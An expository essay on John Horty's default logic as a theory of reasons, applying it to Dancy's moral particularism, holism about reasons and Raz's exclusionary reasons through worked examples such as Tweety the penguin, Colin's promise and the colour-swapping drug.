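# John Horty on moral particularism, holism about reasons and exclusionary reasons

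## Dancy's particularism and Horty's logic of defaults

Moral particularism is the view that sound moral judgement does not depend on general principles. Its best-known defender, the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, bases his argument on the claim that a consideration that favours an act in one situation may be no reason for it, or even a reason against it, in another. The logician John Horty accepts this claim but denies that it rules out general principles. In *Reasons as Defaults* (2007), a paper in *Philosophers' Imprint*, Horty explains reasons in terms of defaults, which are rules that hold unless something interferes, and uses this theory to examine Dancy's argument. He develops the theory in a 2012 book of the same name. Both works build on default logic, a formal system for reasoning with rules that have exceptions, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980.

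### Particularism, generalism and holism

Philosophers use "moral principle" in two senses. In the first, which Dancy's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Particularism*, calls the absolute conception, the principle against breaking promises means that every act of promise-breaking is wrong overall, whatever else there is to say for it. On the contributory conception, it means only that breaking a promise counts against an act. The same act may be better in some other respect, for instance because the agent meant it kindly, and the principle does not settle how the two add up. W. D. Ross's theory of prima facie duties, from 1930, is the classic ethics of contributory principles. Absolute principles are easier to attack, because two that conflict in a single case cannot both be true, and real cases often contain moral reasons on both sides. Dancy rejects both kinds of principle,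 but his dispute with Horty concerns the contributory kind.

Dancy's 2004 book *Ethics without Principles* defines particularism as the thesis that moral thought and judgement are possible without "a suitable supply of moral principles", and generalism as its negation. Timothy Chappell (2005), reviewing the book, objects that this definition, read literally, makes particularism obviously true. People can think morally without principles, just as they can type a novel with their elbows, but the interesting question is whether they can do it well. Chappell therefore takes Dancy to be claiming that healthy moral thought does not need principles, which a generalist can at least deny.

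Horty distinguishes moderate particularism, which gives principles a limited role, from extreme particularism, which gives them none. The moderate version is hard to dispute. Chappell counts it a truism that people often need judgement to settle hard cases, or even to apply a rule, and nearly everyone agrees that no single principle settles all ethical questions. Horty argues against the extreme version, but Dancy's wording does not always go that far. In his encyclopedia entry, Dancy describes the flat denial that there are defensible moral principles as particularism "at its most trenchant". He suggests that the strongest defensible version may allow some principles while denying that the rationality of moral thought depends on them. An argument that principles have some role would refute the flat denial but not this second version.

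Holism about reasons is the thesis that what is a reason in one case may be no reason, or an opposite reason, in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark. That the remark would be funny can be a reason to make it, a reason to keep quiet, or no reason at all, depending on the context. If the remark would also be offensive, a holist can hold that its being funny no longer counts in its favour at all, rather than that it counts a little and is outweighed by the offence. Holism claims only that any consideration that is a reason could work differently in some other case, so some considerations might still happen to be reasons of the same kind everywhere. Dancy calls the opposing view atomism and attributes it to Ross and R. M. Hare. He thinks holism holds for reasons for belief and for ordinary reasons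 for action, and sees no ground for making moral reasons an exception. Holism leads him to reject principles, because he takes a principle to pick out a consideration that always counts the same way.

### Why weighing is not enough

Assessing that move requires some account of how reasons support actions and conclusions, and the usual account is a metaphor of weighing. In a letter of 1772, Benjamin Franklin recommended writing the reasons for and against a decision in two columns and striking out those that balance. John Broome's more recent version gives each reason a weight, but allows that the weight may be vaguer than a number and that the weights may combine in a complicated way. The metaphor leaves too much open to explain how a set of reasons yields a verdict.

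Nair and Horty (2014), in *The Logic of Reasons*, raise a problem for the view that we decide what we ought to do just by weighing reasons. A woman has arranged to meet Emma for lunch and on the way finds her friend Max drowning in a canal. Weighing seems to give the right answer, since the reason to rescue Max is weightier. But the two reasons compete only because she cannot do both, and she may have reached that belief by weighing other reasons, for example about the available transport. She has to settle whether she can do both before she decides what she ought to do. If she first decided that she ought to do both, and then inferred that both must be possible because "ought" implies "can", she would be reasoning backwards. So even where weighing works, it needs a structure that fixes the order in which questions are settled.

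Other cases involve considerations that bear on reasons rather than on the question being decided. Eric and Susan are looking at Tweety from a distance. Eric says that Tweety is a bird and Susan denies it. Rachael then mentions that Eric's eyesight is poor. Her remark is not evidence about what Tweety is, so it belongs in neither of Franklin's columns, but it may be enough to justify siding with Susan. In a more extreme case, which epistemologists call undercutting defeat, one consideration stops another from being a reason at all. A defender of weighing can fairly reply that Rachael's remark changes the weights before the weighing begins. But this reply concedes that people reason about weights, and the metaphor doesn't explain how they do so.

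### Defaults, priorities and scenarios

Ordinary deductive logic cannot fill the gap by itself, because its conclusions still follow when any premise is added. But someone who learns that Tweety is a bird and concludes that he flies will withdraw that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Reiter's logic allows such withdrawals by adding defaults to deductive logic.

A default is a rule A → B that lets one conclude B, or favours doing B, once A is established, unless something interferes. "Birds fly" is a general default, and "if Tweety is a bird, he flies" is an instance of it. A default theory consists of a set W of facts, a set D of defaults, and a priority ordering on the defaults, where δ < δ′ means that δ′ is stronger. The ordering is partial, so two defaults may be unranked relative to each other. According to Horty's lecture slides, *Developing Default Logic as a Theory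 of Reasons*, one default may outrank another because it is more specific, or because it rests on a more reliable informant or a higher authority. People can also work out priorities by reasoning, but the basic theory treats them as fixed.

The theory also treats the defaults as given. Richmond Thomason (2012), reviewing *Reasons as Defaults*, regards this as a serious gap in any fuller account of a reasoning agent. Someone who accepts "birds fly" and then meets a bird that does not fly has found either an exception to the default or evidence against it, and Thomason doubts that anyone has a good account of the difference. Horty's logic is meant only to determine what follows from given facts, defaults and priorities among those defaults.

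A scenario S is the set of defaults in D that the reasoner has accepted. A proper scenario is one that an ideal reasoner could settle on. Horty uses four definitions to identify the proper scenarios. Below, Prem(δ) and Conc(δ) are the premise and conclusion of a default δ, Conc(S) is the set of conclusions of all the defaults in S, and ⊢ means "entails by ordinary logic".

- Triggered(S) = {δ ∈ D : W ∪ Conc(S) ⊢ Prem(δ)}. These are the defaults whose premises follow from the facts and the accepted conclusions.
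- Conflicted(S) = {δ ∈ D : W ∪ Conc(S) ⊢ ¬Conc(δ)}. Here the facts and the accepted conclusions already rule out what the default recommends.
- Defeated(S) = {δ ∈ D : there is a δ′ ∈ Triggered(S) such that δ < δ′ and Conc(δ′) ⊢ ¬Conc(δ)}. A default falls into this set when a stronger triggered default supports a contrary conclusion.
- Binding(S) contains the defaults that are in Triggered(S) but in neither Conflicted(S) nor Defeated(S).

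The first definition includes accepted conclusions as well as facts because defaults can form chains. Suppose the only fact is that Eric has said Tweety is a bird. The default "birds fly" is triggered only once the reasoner accepts another default, that what Eric says is true, and so concludes that Tweety is a bird.

Under Horty's definition of defeat, the stronger reason wins, as in the weighing picture. But the definition compares defaults one pair at a time, so two weaker defaults cannot combine to defeat a stronger one, whereas Franklin let two reasons on one side cancel a single reason on the other. To let the weaker defaults prevail together, a theorist has to add a further default with both considerations in its premise and a suitably high priority. Nair and Horty list how reasons accrue among the questions that existing theories, including Horty's, treat inadequately or not at all.

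Binding defaults represent the reasons that are good ones in the light of a given scenario. An ideal reasoner should accept all of these and nothing else, which gives the condition for a proper scenario:

S = Binding(S)

Because S appears on both sides, one cannot compute it directly from the facts. Instead, one proposes a scenario, works out which defaults are binding in it, and checks whether the result is the same scenario.

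*Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024), which applies Horty's theory to the design of artificial moral agents, adopts this equation as the definition of a proper scenario. The equation is a simplification, as Horty points out with a theory that has no facts and the single default A → A. A reasoner who accepts this default concludes A, which triggers the default, and nothing conflicts with it or defeats it. The scenario therefore satisfies the equation, although the only support for A is A itself. A full definition must also require that the chain of accepted defaults start from the facts. The cases that matter for the dispute with Dancy contain no such loops, so the equation is enough for them.

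### The penguin and the Quaker

Let P mean that Tweety is a penguin, B that he is a bird and F that he flies. The theory is:

W = {P, B}
δ1 = B → F
δ2 = P → ¬F
δ1 < δ2

The second default is stronger because it is more specific. Two defaults make four possible scenarios. Since W contains both premises, both defaults are triggered in all four, and the remaining definitions give these results:

| Scenario S | Conclusions accepted | Conflicted | Defeated | Binding(S) | S = Binding(S)? |
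|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | none | none | δ1 | {δ2} | no |
| {δ1} | F | δ2 | δ1 | ∅ | no |
| {δ2} | ¬F | δ1 | δ1 | {δ2} | yes |
| {δ1, δ2} | F and ¬F | δ1, δ2 | δ1 | ∅ | no |

The empty scenario fails because it leaves out a default that the reasoner should accept. Accepting both defaults yields a contradiction, which entails everything, including the negation of each default's conclusion, so neither default is binding. The scenario {δ1} fails because of the priority ordering. A reasoner who has accepted that Tweety flies finds δ2 conflicted, so this scenario would pass if conflict were the only test. But δ2 is still triggered, and because it is stronger than δ1, it defeats δ1 even though the reasoner has not accepted δ2. Only {δ2} survives, so the ideal reasoner concludes that Tweety does not fly.

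Without P among the facts, δ2 is not triggered, the only proper scenario is {δ1}, and we conclude that Tweety flies. Adding P back removes that conclusion, although neither default has changed.

Without a priority between the defaults, there can be more than one proper scenario. In Reiter's example, Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican. One default leads from being a Quaker to being a pacifist, another from being a Republican to not being one, and neither outranks the other. Accepting either default makes the other conflicted, so each alone forms a proper scenario. The empty scenario and the scenario containing both defaults are not proper. A cautious reasoner will believe only what both proper scenarios support, and so will form no view on Nixon's pacifism. When the defaults concern action, Horty thinks two policies are workable. A person ought to do either whatever some proper scenario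 supports, which allows for real moral conflicts, or only what every proper scenario supports, which rules them out. A theory may also have no proper scenario, though only in odd cases, such as when accepting a default triggers a stronger default against it.

### Reasons as premises of triggered defaults

For Horty, a reason is the premise of a triggered default, and it is a reason for that default's conclusion. In the penguin case, P is a reason to believe ¬F. B is still a reason to believe F, because δ1 is triggered in the scenario {δ2} even though δ2 defeats it. Thomason's summary of the book instead describes reasons as the premises of "used" defaults, meaning those in the scenario itself. On that reading, Tweety's being a bird would be no reason to think that he flies once we knew he was a penguin. Horty's slides specify triggered defaults, and his theory needs that wording. It has to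 distinguish a reason that a stronger one outweighs from a consideration that is no reason at all, since holism concerns cases of the second kind.

The definition also distinguishes reasons from rules. John Pollock, who developed the main rival theory, used the word "reason" both for a rule and for its premise, which Nair and Horty find confusing. In Horty's usage, the default B → F is never itself a reason, and it can remain in D unchanged from case to case. But Tweety's being a bird is a reason to believe that he flies only when the facts and accepted conclusions establish that he is a bird and nothing has excluded the default from consideration.

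## Exclusionary reasons in default logic: Colin's promise

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz introduced the idea of an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on certain other reasons, in the 1970s. He used it to explain promises, orders, decisions and the authority of law. One of his examples concerns Colin, who is deciding whether to send his son to a private school. As Nair and Horty retell the case, the school offers an excellent education and a more varied group of friends, but it is expensive, and Colin fears that choosing it would undermine his support for public education. He has also promised his wife that, in all decisions about the boy's education, he will consider only reasons that bear directly on the boy's interests.

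Raz calls this promise a second-order reason because it bears on Colin's other reasons rather than on the choice itself. Cost and good teaching are first-order reasons, since they count for or against an act. Raz denies that the promise is one more reason for choosing the private school, because it favours neither school. If the boy would do better at the public school, it would require Colin to set aside, for example, any wish to impress the neighbours with a private one. If the promise merely outweighed the cost, a large enough rise in the fees could reverse the decision, but Colin has promised to disregard higher fees too.

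### The drug and the antidote

Nair and Horty describe an exclusionary reason, on this interpretation, as "nothing but an undercutting defeater in the practical domain". Pollock first distinguished undercutting from rebutting defeat. In the standard example, an object looks red, which is normally a reason to believe that it is red. If a reliable friend says that it isn't red, her statement rebuts that reason by supporting the opposite conclusion. Suppose instead that the observer has taken a drug that makes everything look red. The drug is an undercutting defeater because it stops the object's appearance from being a reason to believe that it is red. It is no evidence that the object is some other colour, since red things look red to drugged people too.

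Pollock treats undercutting as a separate form of defeat, with its own definition. Horty keeps only rebutting defeat and changes what it takes for a default to be triggered. He adds a predicate Out to the language, where Out(δ) means that the default δ is excluded. Defaults can have statements of this kind as their conclusions, so a reasoner can work out which defaults to disregard. Two definitions then do the work:

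- Excluded(S) = {δ ∈ D : W ∪ Conc(S) ⊢ Out(δ)}. These are the defaults that the facts and the accepted conclusions rule out of consideration.
- Triggered(S) = {δ ∈ D : δ ∉ Excluded(S) and W ∪ Conc(S) ⊢ Prem(δ)}. A default now needs an established premise and must also not be excluded.

The definitions of conflict, defeat and binding defaults stay as they were. Because an excluded default is not triggered, it provides no reason and can't defeat other defaults.

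Let L mean that the object looks red, R that it is red, and F that the friend says it is not. The defaults are:

δ1 = L → R
δ2 = F → ¬R
δ3 = Drug → Out(δ1)
δ4 = Antidote → Out(δ3)

The friend is more reliable than the observer's eyes, so δ1 < δ2, and Horty also ranks δ1 < δ3 < δ4. The results depend on which facts are in W:

| Facts | Excluded default | Proper scenario | Conclusion about colour |
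|---|---|---|---|
| L, F | none | {δ2} | not red |
| L, Drug | δ1 | {δ3} | none |
| L, Drug, Antidote | δ3 | {δ1, δ4} | red |

When only the friend interferes, δ1 is still triggered, so the object's appearance is still a reason, but a stronger one defeats it. With the drug, the appearance is not a reason at all. The antidote excludes the default that excluded δ1, so the appearance becomes a reason again, even though the antidote gives no new evidence that the object is red.

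Nair and Horty acknowledge that Pollock's theory gives an account of at least one example that Horty's does not. If Eric's only assertion is that he himself is unreliable, then believing him is a reason to disregard what he said. In the simplest version, a default has an established premise, and its conclusion is that the default itself is excluded. The default is binding if the reasoner leaves it out and excluded if the reasoner accepts it, so there is no proper scenario.

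### Colin's case worked through

Horty's simplified version of Colin's dilemma has one first-order reason on each side. E means that the private school provides a good education, and U means that choosing it would undermine support for public education. S means that Colin sends his son to the private school, and does not stand for a scenario here.

δ1 = E → S
δ2 = U → ¬S
δ3 = ¬Welfare(δ2) → Out(δ2)

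Welfare(δ2) means that δ2 concerns the son's welfare. The third default is an instance of a general rule, ¬Welfare(δ) → Out(δ), which excludes any default that does not concern his welfare. The facts are E, U and ¬Welfare(δ2).

Without δ3, the two unranked first-order defaults would give two proper scenarios, {δ1} and {δ2}, as in the Nixon example. Adding δ3 leaves {δ1, δ3} as the only proper scenario. Colin concludes Out(δ2), so δ2 is not triggered and δ1 supports S unopposed. The result would be the same if δ2 were much stronger than δ1, because δ2 is no longer weighed against it. This captures Raz's claim that the promise does not work by outweighing.

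The simplified version leaves the promise out of the formula. By Horty's definition of a reason, the exclusionary reason is the premise of δ3, that the concern about public education does not bear on the boy's welfare. Raz, however, takes the promise to be the exclusionary reason. Adding the promise to both the premise of δ3 and the facts would make the formalization agree with Raz without changing the verdict.

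### Why Horty gave up the threshold

In his 2007 paper, Horty treated exclusion as a matter of priority. This required a theory in which people can reason about priorities instead of taking them as given, so he let statements such as δ1 < δ2 appear as facts or as conclusions of defaults, and let each scenario determine its own ordering. In an extended version of the Nixon example, one default supports ranking the Quaker default above the Republican one, and another supports the reverse. If a further default ranks the first of these above the second, the only proper scenario includes the conclusion that Nixon is a pacifist.

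The 2007 account adds a priority threshold, τ, and a reasoner disregards any default ranked below it. Learning about the drug is then a reason to rank the default "what looks red is red" below τ. This fits the legal theorist Stephen Perry's description of exclusionary reasons, in which people treat first-order reasons as having zero weight. Dancy and the philosopher Mark Schroeder hold similar views of undercutting.

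But the threshold has an unwanted consequence, which Horty calls downward closure. If δ is below τ and δ′ is weaker than δ, then δ′ is below τ as well. Excluding a default therefore excludes every weaker one. Horty tests this with a single formal structure and two stories:

δ1 = A → P
δ2 = B → ¬P
δ3 = C → Out(δ2)
δ1 < δ2 < δ3

In one story, the ordering represents the reliability of three mathematicians. The least reliable says he has proved a conjecture P, and a more reliable colleague says she has proved its negation. The most reliable then says this colleague is too unreliable to trust. Anyone who accepts this should also disregard the first, who is even less reliable, so downward closure gives the right answer.

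In the other story, a captain orders a soldier to do P, a major orders him not to, and a colonel orders him to ignore the major's command. The soldier should do P, because the colonel has cancelled only the major's order and the captain's still stands, even though a captain ranks below a major. The Out account gives this result, since its proper scenario is {δ1, δ3}, while downward closure would exclude the captain's order too.

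A defender of the threshold could reply that the colonel has demoted this one order of the major's below the captain's. The captain's order would then be the stronger of the two and could stay above τ. This reply preserves the verdict, but the priority ordering no longer reflects military rank, which has not changed. A theory with Out can exclude a single order without changing the ranking. It can also handle the mathematicians if we add to the facts that whenever a default is out, every weaker default is out too. The proper scenario is then {δ3}, with no conclusion about P. Horty keeps the name "exclusionary default theories" in his 2012 book, which also discusses downward closure.

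The difference between lowering a default's priority and excluding it also matters in law. A 2022 paper in *Artificial Intelligence and Law* uses Horty's theory to compare two views of precedent. A past decision might give later courts a reason to rank the considerations behind it above the opposing ones, or it might undercut the opposing ones. In Horty's terms, a default with a lower priority can still be triggered and will prevail if nothing stronger opposes it, whereas an excluded default contributes nothing even when it is unopposed.

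### Can a weaker default exclude a stronger one?

A weaker reason can't rebut a stronger one. It is less clear whether it can undercut a stronger one, and Pollock and Horty disagree. Suppose Eric says that Tweety is a bird, and Rachael, who is less reliable than Eric, says that Eric is unreliable. Nair and Horty see why the reasons' relative strength might seem irrelevant, since Eric is talking about Tweety and Rachael about Eric. But they admit that it can also seem odd for the less reliable person to discredit the more reliable one.

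Pollock requires an undercutter to be at least as strong as its target. He relies on the principle that a belief unjustified by a low standard of justification is also unjustified by any higher standard. If Rachael's word could undercut Eric's, the principle would fail. A low standard would admit both statements, and the belief that Tweety is a bird would be unjustified. A higher standard might admit only Eric's statement, and the belief would then be justified.

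Horty rejects Pollock's principle, citing the different standards of evidence in law and the example of a jailhouse informant. To fill in the example, suppose an informant tells the police that an otherwise credible witness cannot be trusted. That may be enough to stop the police from relying on the witness while they decide whom to investigate, but a court with stricter standards might disregard the informant and accept the witness. If that is reasonable, a stricter standard can restore a belief that a laxer one had undermined. The example makes the principle doubtful as a general rule, though one could also say that the police should never have listened to the informant.

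In Horty's theory, a weaker default can exclude a stronger one. If δ1 = A → Out(δ2), δ2 = B → P and δ1 < δ2, the proper scenario is {δ1}, and P does not follow. But a captain should not be able to cancel a colonel's order. For such cases Horty tentatively suggests protected defaults, whose conclusions include the claim that they are not excluded. He replaces δ2 with B → (P ∧ ¬Out(δ2)). The two defaults now have contradictory conclusions, so the stronger can defeat the weaker in the ordinary way, and Horty gives {δ2} as the proper scenario.

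By his own definitions, however, {δ1} also passes the test. A reasoner who has accepted δ1 has already concluded Out(δ2), so δ2 is not triggered and can't defeat anything. There are then two proper scenarios, and a cautious reasoner will not conclude P. A separate default, B → ¬Out(δ2), ranked above δ1, solves the problem. Excluding δ2 leaves this default in place, and it defeats δ1. The colonel's authority thus has to support both the order itself and a further conclusion that nobody of lower rank may cancel it.

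### Do excluded reasons still count?

Horty and Raz disagree about what happens to Colin's concern for public education once he has made his promise. In Horty's theory, the concern stops being a reason, and the proper scenario is {δ1, δ3} whether or not U is true. For Raz, the concern remains a good reason against the private school, but the promise is a reason not to act on that concern. Heuer explains in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons* that Raz therefore recognises two oughts. People ought to conform to the balance of all their first-order reasons, and they also ought not to be guided by the excluded ones. In her version of the school case, a parent keeps the promise by choosing a distant and expensive school, but still has reason to avoid the fees and the long commute. If the cheap local school happens to be the best one for the child, the parent is lucky, because choosing it also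 satisfies the excluded reasons.

Applying Horty's theory twice, with and without δ3, recovers part of this. If the concern about public education is the stronger first-order reason, the theory without δ3 implies that Colin ought to choose the public school. The full theory implies the opposite, and the difference might explain his regret. But both verdicts are about which school Colin ought to choose, whereas Raz's exclusion is about the reasons for which he may choose it.

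Hatzistavrou (2012), in *Motivation, Reconsideration and Exclusionary Reasons*, distinguishes two models of exclusionary reasons in Raz. On the motivational model, which Raz endorses, an exclusionary reason is a reason not to be moved to act by certain considerations. On the reconsideration model, which Hatzistavrou finds in Raz's remarks on decisions, it is a reason not to reopen the question that those considerations were meant to settle. Someone who has rightly decided to holiday on Santorini may still daydream about the beaches of Chalkidiki, but has reason not to deliberate again about where to go. Hatzistavrou thinks that decisions, personal rules and legitimate orders exclude in both ways. He leaves promises aside, and agrees with an earlier critic, Chaim Gans, that Raz never gave a clear example of how they exclude. Horty's Out fits neither model exactly, because it determines which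 considerations can support a conclusion, not what may motivate a person or when to stop deliberating.

Moore (2023), in *Requiem for a Concept*, calls this the justificatory sense of exclusion, in which an excluded reason no longer counts towards the rightness of the act. He contrasts it with Raz's motivational sense and with a heuristic sense, in which people have reason not to think any further about certain matters. The distinction helps to show which objections apply to Horty. In 1989, for example, Moore argued that people cannot choose which of their motives will cause an action, so nobody can have a reason to make that choice. Hatzistavrou answers that a smoker who has given up need not stop wanting cigarettes, as long as she can keep the desire from determining what she does. This dispute does not affect Horty's theory, because the theory does not require Colin to choose his motives.

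Moore's objection to justificatory exclusion does affect Horty. Moore holds that valid reasons always count, and that a promise or an order cannot remove their force. He thinks that when such reasons seem to be excluded, they have usually been outweighed. He illustrates this with a comparison that Raz once suggested to him. Someone below a dam sees no water until it spills over the top, but all the water behind the dam has helped raise the water level. Similarly, bad consequences count against keeping a moral rule even when they are not bad enough to justify breaking it.

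If Moore is right, Colin's δ3 is a bad default, because making a promise does not stop U from being a reason. This would not affect the logic, which takes defaults as given, or δ3 in the drug case. Moore concedes that people commonly think of promises and orders as excluding reasons in the justificatory sense, although he believes they are mistaken. So even on his view, Horty's theory could correctly describe how people reason about promises.

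Raz's own work gives Horty some support. Raz held that when two parties submit a dispute to an arbitrator, the decision replaces the reasons on which the arbitrator based it, so counting those reasons alongside the decision would count them twice. Moore points out that double counting is a mistake about which reasons count and has nothing to do with motives. In a 2021 manuscript, Raz declined to commit himself on whether exclusionary reasons, as he understood them, best explain such cases.

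Adams (*In defense of exclusionary reasons*) agrees that exclusion concerns which reasons count but denies that it is a form of undercutting. He gives the example of Kelly, who is deciding whether to eat a hamburger. Adding something rotten to the burger would undercut its tastiness as a reason for eating it. If Kelly is a vegetarian, the burger is just as tasty, but a vegetarian does not decide whether to eat it based on its taste. Kelly may regret missing it, and a companion may still eat it because it is tasty. For Adams, undercutting depends on the circumstances, whereas exclusion depends on the kind of choice someone is making. Colin's promise turns his choice into one about schooling under the constraints of the promise, without changing anything about the school.

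The rotten burger fits Pollock's kind of undercutting poorly. It no longer tastes good, so in Horty's theory the default from tastiness to eating would lack an established premise. In the drug case the premise still holds, because the object still looks red. But Adams's main distinction does not depend on the rotten burger, and it counts against Nair and Horty's claim that exclusion is *nothing but* undercutting. The formalism can partly accommodate the distinction. Because Out applies to individual defaults, it can remove Kelly's reason for eating the burger and leave the companion's in place. However, the formalism doesn't supply Adams's explanation of why only Kelly's reason should be removed.

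Himma (2024), in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, accepts that the concept may be coherent but argues that deliberation never needs it. He discusses Raz's example of Ann, who must accept or refuse a complicated investment by midnight and is too tired to trust her judgement. Raz says she refuses because she has a reason not to act on the merits of the offer. Himma replies that the balance of first-order reasons explains her decision just as well. For instance, the risk of making an expensive mistake while tired is an ordinary reason against investing that night.

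Colin's case can be redescribed similarly. Perhaps his promise gives him a strong first-order reason to choose whichever school is better for his son. He would still have to leave the fees and public education aside while working out which school that is, but Himma could say that Colin is then just answering a narrower question. This strategy fails for the drug. If we represented the drug as a weighty reason on the other side, the observer would conclude that the object is not red, when he should draw no conclusion about its colour. So even if Himma is right about action, a logic that also covers belief needs Out or some other way of removing a reason without opposing it.

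## Holism and general principles: the object that looks red

Dancy also uses a drug to make a point about reasons, but his drug swaps colours instead of making everything look red. The example supports his argument from holism against moral principles, which has two premises:

1. A moral principle specifies a feature that counts the same way wherever it occurs.
2. According to holism, the features that give us reasons do not count the same way wherever they occur.
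3. So moral principles have nothing to specify.

On the contributory reading of premise 1, a single case in which an act's being a lie does not count against it would refute the principle against lying. In *Contours of the Practical Landscape*, McNaughton and Rawling cite Dancy's example of games in which lying is part of the fun. Dancy adds in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate, but that this is no reason to do it. An act's illegality is usually a reason against it, but can be a reason for it when the point is to protest the law.

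Berker (2007) notes in *Particular Reasons* that Dancy has conceded there may be a "privileged few" exceptions to premise 2, probably including the intentional infliction of undeserved pain. Stated carefully, then, Dancy's conclusion is that too few features behave uniformly for morality to depend on them.

### The colour-swapping drug

Suppose I believe I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, and the object in front of me looks red. Dancy holds that its appearance is now no reason at all to believe it is red, and is instead a reason to believe it is blue. He explicitly rejects the view that the appearance is still some reason to believe the object is red but is outweighed by contrary reasons.

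Horty's theory can represent both descriptions. Let L mean that the object looks red, R that it is red, and D that the observer has taken the colour-swapping drug. The description that Dancy rejects needs two defaults, with δ1 < δ2:

δ1 = L → R
δ2 = L ∧ D → ¬R

Dancy's description needs one more, which uses the predicate Out to exclude δ1:

δ3 = D → Out(δ1)

| Defaults | Facts | Proper scenario | Conclusion | Is L a reason for R? |
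|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ1, δ2 | L | {δ1} | red | yes |
| δ1, δ2 | L, D | {δ2} | not red | yes, but δ2 defeats it |
| δ1, δ2, δ3 | L | {δ1} | red | yes |
| δ1, δ2, δ3 | L, D | {δ2, δ3} | not red | no |

With only the first two defaults, δ1 is still triggered after the observer takes the drug. The appearance therefore remains a reason to believe that the object is red, but a stronger reason defeats it. Once we add δ3, the observer concludes Out(δ1), so δ1 is not triggered and L is not a reason for R. The ranking of δ1 below δ2 then makes no difference, because δ1 no longer conflicts with δ2.

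Both versions lead to the same belief about the object's colour, so we cannot tell from the verdict alone which is right. A variation on the case favours Dancy's description. Suppose the observer took the drug some hours ago and cannot tell whether it has worn off. This uncertainty should exclude δ2, since he can no longer infer that things that look red are not red. If δ1 and δ2 were the only other defaults, δ1 would be unopposed and he would conclude, too confidently, that the object is red. With δ3, he draws no conclusion about its colour, which seems right.

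The last two rows of the table contain Horty's answer to the argument from holism. Both rows have the same three defaults and differ only in the facts, yet L is a reason for R in one row and not in the other, as holism says can happen. Since this is a consistent case in which reasons vary with context and general rules determine how they vary, holism does not entail that there are no general rules.

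The example shows only that one consideration can stop being a reason, whereas holism is the view that any consideration can. The theory can allow for this too. In Colin's case, a general rule excluded every default that did not concern his son's welfare. We could similarly adopt the rule Misleading(δ) → Out(δ) and let it apply to every default, including its own instances. Any default's premise would then fail to be a reason under some possible facts, but the list of general rules would remain short.

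### Two meanings of "principle"

With premise 1, Dancy's argument is valid. If a principle must pick out a feature that always counts the same way, and no feature does so, there are no principles. Horty's example shows that holism does not lead to this conclusion without premise 1. Horty attributes their disagreement to different meanings of "principle". Dancy means a statement of the constant force of a reason, while Horty means a default, which helps to determine what is a reason in a given situation. The default L → R does not imply that looking red is always a reason to believe that something is red.

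Horty argues that principles of this second kind have content because the logic determines what follows from them. A critic may suspect that calling lying "wrong by default" means only that lying is wrong except when it isn't, which is undeniable but gives no guidance. But if the only relevant fact is that an act is a lie, someone who accepts the default from lying to wrongness has to conclude that the act is wrong, whereas someone who accepts only the critic's version can conclude nothing about it. The default also has definite effects in more complicated cases, such as creating a conflict when another default of equal or unranked priority favours the lie.

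This answers the charge of triviality, but a default's consequences depend on the rest of the theory. If a generalist responds to every awkward case by adding another default that excludes the first, no case can count against the original principle. The defaults are testable only if the generalist commits to the exclusions before looking at the cases.

### When looking red is a reason for "not red"

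So far the model captures only half of what Dancy says about the drug. He thinks the object's looking red stops being a reason to believe that it is red and becomes a reason to believe that it is not. In the model, however, the premise of δ2 is L ∧ D, so the reason for ¬R is that the object looks red *and* the observer has taken the drug.

Horty explains the difference by how people talk about reasons. He takes L ∧ D to be the real reason, and thinks speakers usually mention only the part that is new to their audience. If everyone knows about the drug, "it looks red to him" is a good answer when someone asks why the observer thinks the object is blue. If everyone knows how the object looks but not that he has taken the drug, the natural answer is "he has taken a drug that swaps colours". Someone who took the first answer as proof that L is the whole reason would also have to take the second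 as proof that D is.

Dancy can resist this by distinguishing reasons from enabling conditions. A promise gives me a reason to do what I promised, perhaps only if nobody forced me to make it. But the absence of force is not itself a reason to keep the promise, and Dancy denies that it is part of a larger reason. It enables the promise to be a reason. Similarly, he could say that the drug enables the object's appearance to be a reason for thinking that it is blue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on particularism and generalism notes a worry about including such conditions in reasons. If a reason is a large complex of facts, the same reason will seldom recur, and it becomes doubtful that people act for reasons at all. Horty's L ∧ D is small enough to avoid most of this worry. The premise doesn't have to include the absence of further interference, because the definition of triggering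 already covers it.

Horty's theory can also represent the reversal as Dancy describes it, without the appeal to how people talk. Let ⊤ be a statement that is trivially true, which Horty uses as the premise of defaults that need no special condition. We keep δ1 and δ3 and replace δ2 with three defaults:

δ4 = L → ¬R
δ5 = ⊤ → Out(δ4)
δ6 = D → Out(δ5)

Normally δ5 excludes δ4, so an object's looking red is no reason to think that it isn't red. When the observer has taken the drug, δ6 excludes δ5, so δ4 is no longer excluded. If L is the only fact, the proper scenario is {δ1, δ5} and the conclusion is R. If the facts are L and D, the proper scenario is {δ3, δ4, δ6} and the conclusion is ¬R. In the second case, the triggered default for ¬R has L alone as its premise, and the drug is an enabling condition. So even if Dancy is right that L itself changes from a reason for R into a reason for ¬R,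 fixed general rules can govern the change.

McNaughton and Rawling describe a case in which one fact counts both for and against an action. On a freezing day in Moscow, the cold is a reason to wear a coat, because going without one would be uncomfortable. It is also a reason not to, because going without one would impress the hosts. They conclude that a holist cannot disprove the claim that a feature always counts in favour just by finding a case in which it counts against, because it may do both. The coat case differs from Dancy's drug case, in which the appearance also stops counting in favour of "red".

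### Compatibility and dependence

Horty's model shows that reasons could come from general defaults even if holism is true. This matters more to the argument set out above than to Dancy's considered position, which denies only that moral thought depends on principles. To refute particularism in Dancy's sense, Horty would also have to show that moral thought needs such defaults.

His theory does imply this in one respect. If D is empty, no default is triggered and nothing is a reason. But this follows from his definition of a reason as the premise of a triggered default, which a particularist need not accept. The definition would need independent support, for instance evidence that no other account explains equally well how reasons lead to conclusions.

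McNaughton and Rawling face a similar demand. They accept much of holism but think that some considerations always count the same way. In their view, for example, the fact that an act would cause someone undeserved harm always counts against it. If a man threatens to inflict such harm on several people unless you inflict it on one, harming the one would also prevent more harm, but the harm to that person still counts against the act. Dancy objects that they give no argument that some reasons can vary only if others do not. They concede this, and say that they think morality includes these constant reasons but do not claim that moral thought needs them.

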